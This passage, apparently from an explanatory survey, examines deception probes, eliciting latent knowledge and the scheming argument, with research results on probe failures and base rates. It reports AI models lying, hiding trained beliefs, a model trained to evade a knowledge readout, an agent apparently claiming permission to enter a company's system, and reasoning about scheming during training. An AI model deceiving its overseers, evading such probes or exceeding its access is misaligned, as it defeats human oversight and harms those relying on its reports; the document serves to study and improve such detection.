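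Anthropic has tried to read a model's internal state with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby text did. The model may have had doubts it didn't express. But the tool sometimes produces unfounded descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result weak. Interpreting the 19% would require knowing how often the tool gives the same description when a model is in a simulation and has no reason to doubt it.

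## Judging claims that a probe detects deception

Claude Opus 4.7's statement that it had permission to enter a company's system may have been a lie, a mistake or just something convenient to say. A deception probe flags activations that suggest a model is deceiving someone. It is meant to distinguish these cases without relying on the model's own account.

In the simplest case, deceiving means asserting what one takes to be false in order to make someone believe it. A detector therefore has to track what the speaker believes, what the audience will come to believe, and whether the speaker is aiming at that result. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a parcel has left the warehouse, and it hasn't:

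| Reply | Does the chatbot take it to be false? | Is it aiming at a false belief? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", because its records are wrong | No | No | No |
| "Yes", as a line in a play the customer asked for | Yes | No | No |
| "Yes", to stop the customer cancelling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Most parcels leave the same day", to stop the customer cancelling | No | Yes | Yes |

A probe for known falsehoods would treat the play and the lie alike, and would miss the last reply, which is misleading but true. Berger (2026) gives a courtroom example of such a reply in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. An examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

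### Probes for truth

Work on deception probes grew out of probes for truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran about 6,000 true and false statements through a language model, on topics such as animals, cities and inventions. They trained a small network to predict from the model's activations which statements were true, then tested it on a topic excluded from its training. It did well, which suggested it had found a general signal of truth.

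Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b and got about 82% accuracy on scientific facts. They then negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. A probe that completely ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes may have partly ignored it. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

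Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth without labels. They gave their probe pairs of contradictory statements and trained it to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities it assigns to the two statements. The first term pushes the probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%, but when Levinstein and Herrmann used simple sentences and their negations, accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to spot the negation, which satisfies both terms perfectly well.

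More varied sentences would fix this particular failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a more basic problem would remain. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and for those statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being both true and commonly believed. Requiring the probe's probabilities to be consistent can't separate these properties from truth either, because for any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P plus the probability that it is false or lacks P is always 1. Comparing the probe with a probe of an untrained network would not help, since a trained network may well have learned what people commonly believe.

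### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence from truth probes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Good on simple affirmative statements |
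| Coherence | It is consistent across negations, combinations and paraphrases | The probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues failed on negations |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | Marks and Tegmark (2023) found different directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities |
| Use | The model relies on it as one relies on a belief | Marks and Tegmark edited the state and changed a model's verdicts on whether statements were true |

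Levinstein and Herrmann use the example of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices to explain why a probe's accuracy is not enough. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing whatever his uncle says, but the uncle neither believes these forecasts nor acts on them. Similarly, a probe's verdicts may be accurate but play no part in what the model does.

Marks and Tegmark's edits are the best of this early evidence, but they tested a narrow use, because the model only had to say whether a statement was true. A belief should also guide other choices. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine editing a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the state is a belief, the model might then advise someone to take a newspaper out into the rain instead of an umbrella.

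Uniformity, the requirement that a model track truth in the same way across subjects, is partly a matter of convenience, as its proponents acknowledge. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single probe could read them. This would be a serious limitation for a deception detector, because the lies that matter most may concern subjects on which nobody can train a probe.

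Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but they do not think this settles whether the models have beliefs. On nearly every theory, beliefs and desires also involve dispositions to act, so a model's outputs would have to be stable enough to be best explained as promoting its goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. This requirement matters even more for deception, because deception requires an aim. A truth probe could meet all four standards and still provide no evidence that the model was trying to mislead anyone.

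### A probe for strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe directly on deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes and repeats the method. The training data paired simple facts with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the probe learned to distinguish the model's activations under the two instructions. The score for a new answer is the probe's average reading across the answer's tokens. The alarm threshold is set so that only 1% of ordinary chat answers exceed it.

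The tests used more elaborate situations. In one, which Scheurer and colleagues designed, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie. Another set of tests involved role-playing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate.

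Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across the chat answers, instead of from each answer's average score. When they corrected this, the detection rate on the role-playing tests fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction must have raised the threshold, so the original one would have given more than 1% false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small choices, such as which layer to probe, could greatly change the detection rate.

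The probe could also have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive, or the state of following one, because the instructions differed between the honest and deceptive training examples. If so, it might miss deception that a model starts on its own initiative, without such an instruction.

### Ninety-five real alarms out of 1,094

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, and a probe detects 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, because 1% of 99,900 is 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 8.7%. In general,

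P(deceptive, given an alarm) = db / (db + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of answers that are deceptive, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Catching more deceptive answers would hardly help. Even if the probe caught all 100, only 9.1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to about 49%. Adding a second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first probe's. If the honest answers that triggered the first probe were mostly villains' lines in stories, another probe might well flag the same ones.

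A false-alarm rate also holds only for the kind of text used to measure it. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat answers may give far more false alarms on fiction, debating practice or negotiations. Anyone who reports a detection rate should therefore say which honest answers they used to set the threshold and how common deception is likely to be where people will use the probe.

### Knowing which examples are deceptive

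Both rates in this calculation have to come from correctly labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples for the kind of deception that worries them most. They call this *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

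One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. If researchers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, the model is probably responding to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything. Experimenters can test for strategic deception by changing what the audience knows. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors.

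Role-play causes another difficulty. In one example from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has covered up a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but also described itself snapping to attention. This looks more like writing a scene than trying to fool someone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

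A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. If Gemini believed the prompt, "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie. Researchers often label an answer as a lie because the model answers correctly in another context, but this assumes that the model holds the same belief in both contexts. The coherence tests gave reason to doubt that it always does.

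These problems affect widely used data. One part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, pressures the model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. In an earlier version, the user said that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 sometimes gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, so these answers are hard to count as deception.

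Some of the answers labelled as lies may be true. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for these questions, it disagreed with the key in 34% of the samples labelled as lies by Llama 3.3, compared with 13% of those labelled honest. If the checker was always right, a perfect lie detector would flag only about two thirds of the labelled lies, so it would look mediocre.

Researchers still label lies in much the same way. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026) counts an answer from Liars' Bench as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. The rule is clear, and the study also tests its probes on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. But the rule can't distinguish deceiving a user from following an instruction to say something false.

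Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. If a model writes out a plan to deceive someone before it answers, researchers can label the answer deceptive with little doubt. But such examples can't show whether a probe would detect deception that the model doesn't put into words, which is where a probe would be most useful. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents at work, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If a chatbot that only talks contradicts itself, researchers have no obvious way to tell which statement it believes.

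### Trained liars

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better examples by training 13 models with hidden behaviours and checking that each model's written reasoning showed the relevant belief. One type of model treats every user as a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but answers no when asked whether it knows the user's gender. In its reasoning, it writes that it does know and should deny it. To check that the models had learned more than a way of speaking, they gave them new tasks in which the belief mattered only indirectly. The better of the two base models used the trained gender in 78% of these tasks.

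They tested four detectors. Two were probes, one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and a new one that reads the model's activations when it answers "Did you lie?". The third was a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions, and the fourth was a separate language model that judged the full transcript, including the written reasoning. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers that raise no alarm. Guessing gives 0.5.

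| Detector | Lies the model was prompted to tell | Lies by the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe also scored about 0.5 when an ordinary model was only instructed to hide what it knew about the user's gender, so training the models to lie doesn't fully explain the drop. The probe seems to miss this kind of lie whether it comes from training or instructions. Its AUC on the trained models was still 0.75, so its scores partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary chat was in the wrong place to do this.

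Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, all four detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. It is unknown whether this also holds for trained lies, because the 13 trained models all came from two similar versions of Qwen.

### Flat-earthers and square brackets

A probe can do well on prompted lies by tracking something that usually accompanies them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on three models playing 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character's instructions, so the probes could not use the instructions to tell them apart.

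To find out what the probes were tracking, they built three sets of examples in which truth and a likely substitute pointed in opposite directions:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds a false answer more probable than a true one.
- **The character's belief.** The prompt says that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- **Obedience.** The model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it.

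All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Since the arithmetic is trivial for all three models, this is strong evidence that the probes were not simply detecting truth. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new linear probe, which passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best overall. Its training data included correct answers that broke instructions, so its success on the brackets is not very surprising, and it needs testing on substitutes that its designers didn't think of. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) goes further and replaces the usual true-or-false probe with one that has more classes.

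Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, even in role-play. They do this for safety reasons, because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's motive. This definition is sensible for a misinformation filter, but a probe that meets it detects departures from the assistant's usual beliefs rather than deception. It will flag a model that plays a flat-earther because the user asked it to.

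### Misleading with the truth

Berger tested the opposite case, in which the model says nothing false. He gave three small models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that was not false. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. After seeing two examples of how to deceive without lying, Gemma 2 chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama 3.1 67 times and Mistral 22 times.

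Truth probes that Berger trained on isolated statements flagged 79% to 84% of the lies, but only 47% to 57% of the misleading answers. They also flagged 18% to 28% of the honest answers. When he trained and tested the probes on short dialogues, they flagged 64% to 82% of the misleading answers and at most 19% of the honest ones.

The improvement may not mean that the probes had begun to detect deception. Berger ran the prepared answers through the models without the instruction to deceive, so the activations contained no deceptive aim to detect. The dialogue probes may have been responding to irrelevance, since a remark about predators doesn't answer a question about hippopotamuses. Berger suggests looking for second-order beliefs, meaning the model's representations of what its audience believes. An experimenter could keep the answer the same, vary what the listener already knows, and check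 whether the representation changes. The representation would have to pass the same intervention tests as any other part of a world model.

Smith and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, which is to ask a model follow-up questions about what it has done and apply a falsehood detector to its replies. Asking Bronston whether he had ever had a personal account in Switzerland would have forced him to admit it, refuse to answer or lie.

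### Useful without detecting deception

A detector can be useful even if it only tracks something that tends to accompany deception. A polygraph measures signs of stress, not lying, but it may still give an interrogator a reason to ask more questions. Cooney and colleagues call this the *weak hope* for lie detectors and think it remains plausible.

The base-rate example supports them. An auditor who reads only the 1,094 flagged answers finds 95 of the 100 deceptive ones with about 1% of the work. Most alarms are false, but that matters little if an alarm leads only to a closer look. The probe would still be useful if it were detecting general misbehaviour, since the auditor would want to know about that too. This use requires only that the signal and the deception keep occurring together.

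Probes that detect deception may stop doing so if anyone trains the model to avoid setting them off. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), which introduces a way to read knowledge that a model doesn't reveal, includes a model trained to evade the readout and recommends combining the method with other checks. A developer could accidentally cause the same problem by repeatedly changing a model until a probe stops raising alarms. A probe might be harder to evade if it read a belief the model needed in order to deceive, because hiding the belief could also disrupt the deception.

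A model's deceptions may share no internal state that a probe could detect. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may find each one by searching through possible moves, without any internal state for "discovered attack".

The weak hope does not justify concluding that a model is honest because a probe did not flag its answer. Suppose a probe catches 5% of lies about a hidden goal and wrongly flags 1% of honest denials. Its balanced accuracy is 0.52, the same as the score of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on the trained liars. Someone who initially put the probability that a model was hiding such a goal at 50% would still put it at about 49% after the model denied it and the probe did not flag the denial. To bring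 the probability below 5%, the probe would have to catch about 95% of such lies. Researchers cannot measure whether a probe does this, because they have no real examples of a highly capable model lying about its goals.

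## Judging arguments about hidden knowledge and scheming

Two well-known arguments about AI risk assume that future models will represent a lot about the world. One is about a system that knows more than it reports, and the other is about a system that behaves well in training to gain power later. For each premise in these arguments, we can ask which grade of world model it needs (a map of the current state, a coherent account of change or a simulator) and what evidence supports it.

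### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage people would like. Some actions are too complicated for people to follow, so the system might choose a series that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal but produces footage that looks perfect.

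If the predictor gets the footage right in such a case, Christiano and colleagues think that it must in some sense know about the fake. They want to train another component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can provide correct answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would give those answers:

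- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is in the vault.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage and the actions.

If people judge every training example correctly, the translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so training on those examples can't distinguish them. If people make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes. When the diamond on the pedestal has been replaced with a fake, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the simulator's answer is that it is still there.

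Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make this precise. An answer y to a question about a hidden fact Y is honest if, for every alternative y′,

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o)

where o is what the system observes and P is its own estimate of the probabilities. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally will predict the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either kind of system.

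The second result assumes that training does not favour any optimally performing system over another. Real training tends to favour some solutions, and nobody knows which of these two it would favour. The theorem therefore shows that correct feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

The choice between the two reporters is a version of the earlier question of whether a state represents the world or human opinion. On one view, post-training makes a model's states represent human beliefs. If so, we should expect something like the human simulator. But a single model could represent both the diamond and what people would believe about it, so we have to ask what the particular state that produces the answer represents.

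| Premise | Grade needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor represents where the diamond is, even when the footage is misleading | Simulator, because the actions have not happened yet | Good for the current board in Othello-GPT, but much weaker for long simulations by language models |
| Its picture translates into human terms | Map whose parts match human concepts | Probes can read many simple facts, but often fail in new contexts |
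| A reporter could predict human opinion instead | Map of what people believe | Some signs of a signal for belief that is separate from truth |

The first premise is inferred from the predictor's performance, but a predictor could learn which actions lead to which footage without representing the diamond at all. *Core assumptions of ELK*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the predictor's knowledge as an assumption of the problem and adds that the predictor's concepts may be alien to us. Christiano and colleagues mostly discuss a predictor with a tidy network of causes and effects. They expect real predictors to be messier, but argue that a good method should at least work in the tidy case.

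### Experiments on truth and opinion

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice was in the prompt and to make systematic errors when it was Bob. In Bob's addition problems, for instance, the model treated a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high. Probes trained only on Alice's prompts still tended to find the correct answers on Bob's. On questions harder than those it was trained on, the best probe reached an AUC of about 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between untruthful performance (0.53) and truthful performance (0.87).

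This is good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) similarly recovered a secret word from inside a model they had trained to hint at the word but never say it. But neither experiment separates truth from human opinion. Alice's answers were both true and what a careful person would have said.

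*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer by comparing false statements that people in some past era believed with statements that were false by that era's standards too. Both kinds are false, so a probe that distinguishes them must be detecting something other than truth. The probe's direction was nearly at right angles to that of a truth probe. This suggests that a model can carry separate signals for what is true and what people believed, although the second might only reflect how plausible a statement sounds. The paper also warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

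Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether truth probes follow the facts or the user's expectations. They asked Llama 3.3 to play a dishonest person making statements about the world, and counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. On this test, a probe that followed only the facts should have an AUC near 0, and one that followed only the user's expectations should have an AUC near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, so they did not consistently follow either.

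These probes did about as badly when the model changed its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them. However, when Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller model's activations along a direction that worked across subjects, the model's preference for correct answers fell slightly, whereas most directions specific to one subject raised it slightly. The general direction may therefore be useful for reading the model without being what the model relies on.

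Searching for truth without labels can also turn up opinion instead. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave a model correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. Most of the methods they tested lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods' answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

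Agreement with a user doesn't prove that a model is reporting the user's opinion instead of its own estimate. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models give in to false claims because they treat the claims as evidence and give them too much weight. They found that models also revised their answers in response to outside sources, and still deferred to users when there was no approval to gain. *Not One Belief* (2026) applied a fixed truth probe throughout conversations and found that, in one small model, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. If the model's internal estimate changes, it may be giving an honest but wrong answer.

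*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how ratings affect answers. Laubrock fine-tuned copies of a base model on the same 20,000 conversations plus about 2,000 judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a news text. Some copies got correct labels, and others got labels based on a stereotype, which always attributed the more formal texts to the AI. The models' answers shifted in the direction their labels implied, but what probes could read from the text itself changed little. This is roughly what Christiano and colleagues fear, since the feedback determined how the models used their information.

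Laubrock also shows that a model's answers can differ from what it represents without the model hiding anything. Probes classified negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" as true or false almost perfectly, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected the answers.

Models can also represent more than what people would think. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gave models pairs of blog posts and asked which one a man had written. Pretrained models were much better at this than people, and prompting them with unreliable human labels did not bring out their full ability. A system that only predicted human guesses could not have beaten the humans. The models may still have relied on differences in word use between men and women, which are facts about text as well as about authors.

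### What a schemer would have to represent

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers AIs that understand how people are training them and try to get a high reward. A *schemer* seeks reward in order to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith argues that if doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide range of goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, and that the other goals that would lead to good performance are much more specific.

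| Premise | Grade needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises training and knows what it rewards | Map of its situation | Models can often distinguish tests from real use, but few studies edit the state to see whether it guides behaviour |
| It predicts how its behaviour now will change it | Simulator of training, perhaps a crude one | An OpenAI model wrote about such effects, but could have learned to do so from text |
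| It predicts how behaving well now will help it gain power later | Simulator of events long after training | The tested models were unreliable at long simulations |
| It chooses its present behaviour for the sake of those later events | Use of that simulator for planning | Internal planning over about a line of verse |
| It has a goal that extends beyond the current task | None, since this is about what it aims for | A world model cannot settle this |

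The model's simulator of training could be very simple. It might contain only the rule that developers retrain models that misbehave, which the model applies to itself. The model would not need to predict how each weight would change, just as an employee can behave well on probation without knowing how the company makes its decisions. Poor performance on detailed simulations is therefore only weak evidence against this premise. The third premise is more demanding, because the model has to predict that its goal will survive training and that an opportunity will arise afterwards.

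### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of internal planning comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways the model could have done this. It could have improvised, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could have picked the rhyme first and written towards it.

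Lindsey and colleagues found that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break in a rhyming couplet, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the representation of the planned word there and adding that of another word changed how the line ended. The same edit at other positions had no effect. So the model used a representation of a word it had not yet written.

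To count as planning, the representation should also affect the words before the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this by editing representations of rhymes and checking how soon the new line departed from the original. The edits changed the earlier words more than random sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion weights, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

It is less clear how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, for both rhymes and short answers to questions. But in *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three model families and found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, but that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. They replaced the activations at particular positions and layers, so they could have missed plans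 spread over several.

Planning a rhyme falls far short of scheming. The goal is a word about ten words ahead, the prompt calls for a rhyme, and the model writes every word in between. A schemer would have to plan for events that depend on other people and on changes to its own weights, possibly months later. These experiments show that training to predict the next token can produce some planning, which removes one objection to the scheming argument. They provide almost no evidence for the argument's other premises.

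A model whose internal plans have a short range can still plan further ahead by writing a plan into its reasoning and returning to it, as Claude Mythos 5 did over hundreds of actions in the incident that Anthropic investigated. Evidence about long plans therefore has to come from written reasoning and behaviour as well as from activations.

Dishonest answers also don't show that a model has a schemer's aims. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had a model argue for a conclusion about the gender of a blog's author, then trained it on its own wrong conclusions. Training it on correct conclusions had nearly the same effect on unrelated tests of honesty. They also selected 34 persuasive arguments for the wrong answer. In these cases, a probe on the model's activations before it began reasoning gave the right answer 74% of the time. Training on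 these examples made the model only slightly more dishonest elsewhere. This is mild evidence that training on such errors does not easily make a model deceptive in general, but the training involved short answers and gave the model no chance to benefit from concealing anything.

### Is a system without a world model safe?

If scheming requires a world model, the lack of a coherent one is some reason to think a system is safe. A system that cannot predict the effects of training has no reason to behave well because of them. A system that loses track of what it has told people will also find it hard to keep up a deception.

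A system can do harm without scheming, or even having a coherent picture of what it is doing. Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up its replies in a list, could cause a flood if someone connected it to the controls of a dam. A model that relies on a patchwork of rules can write a dangerous program or delete the wrong files if the rules work well enough in that situation.

A patchwork's failures can also be harder to predict. Suppose a system decides whether to delete a file using 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the file is old and whether its name contains "backup". If the rules can combine these features in any way, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, cases to check, and 10,000 tests would cover less than 1% of them. A system that decided solely by working out whether another copy existed would be much easier to test, and testers could predict what it would do with a kind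 of file it had never encountered.

In Laubrock's experiment, for example, training on correctly labelled news texts improved the model's judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, so that it judged human messages to be more like AI writing than the AI's own. This can happen because features that indicate AI writing in news can indicate the opposite in chats. Someone who tested the model only on articles and textbook summaries would have expected it to do well on chats too.

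A coherent world model makes a system's behaviour easier to predict only if we also know the system's goal. Friedl and colleagues point out that knowing an agent's world model helps to predict its behaviour in new settings, because it helps to show which actions the agent would consider best. They also describe *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system remains capable in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Such a system could do more damage than one that lacked a coherent model and simply stopped working. The lack of a coherent model therefore makes some dangers less likely and others more likely.

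Christiano and colleagues expect that a messy predictor would, if anything, make an honest reporter harder to train. If different parts of the system tracked the diamond in different ways and sometimes disagreed, there might be no single answer for the reporter to translate.

It is also hard to show that a system has no coherent model of the relevant domain. The Manhattan network trained on random walks often failed the compression test even though it had an accurate map. A language model that is bad at chess or at imagining the layout of a room may still represent computer programs well, or know enough about its own training to act on it. To rule out scheming on these grounds, one would have to test what the model can predict about its training and its own future. Failures in other domains are a poor substitute for such tests.
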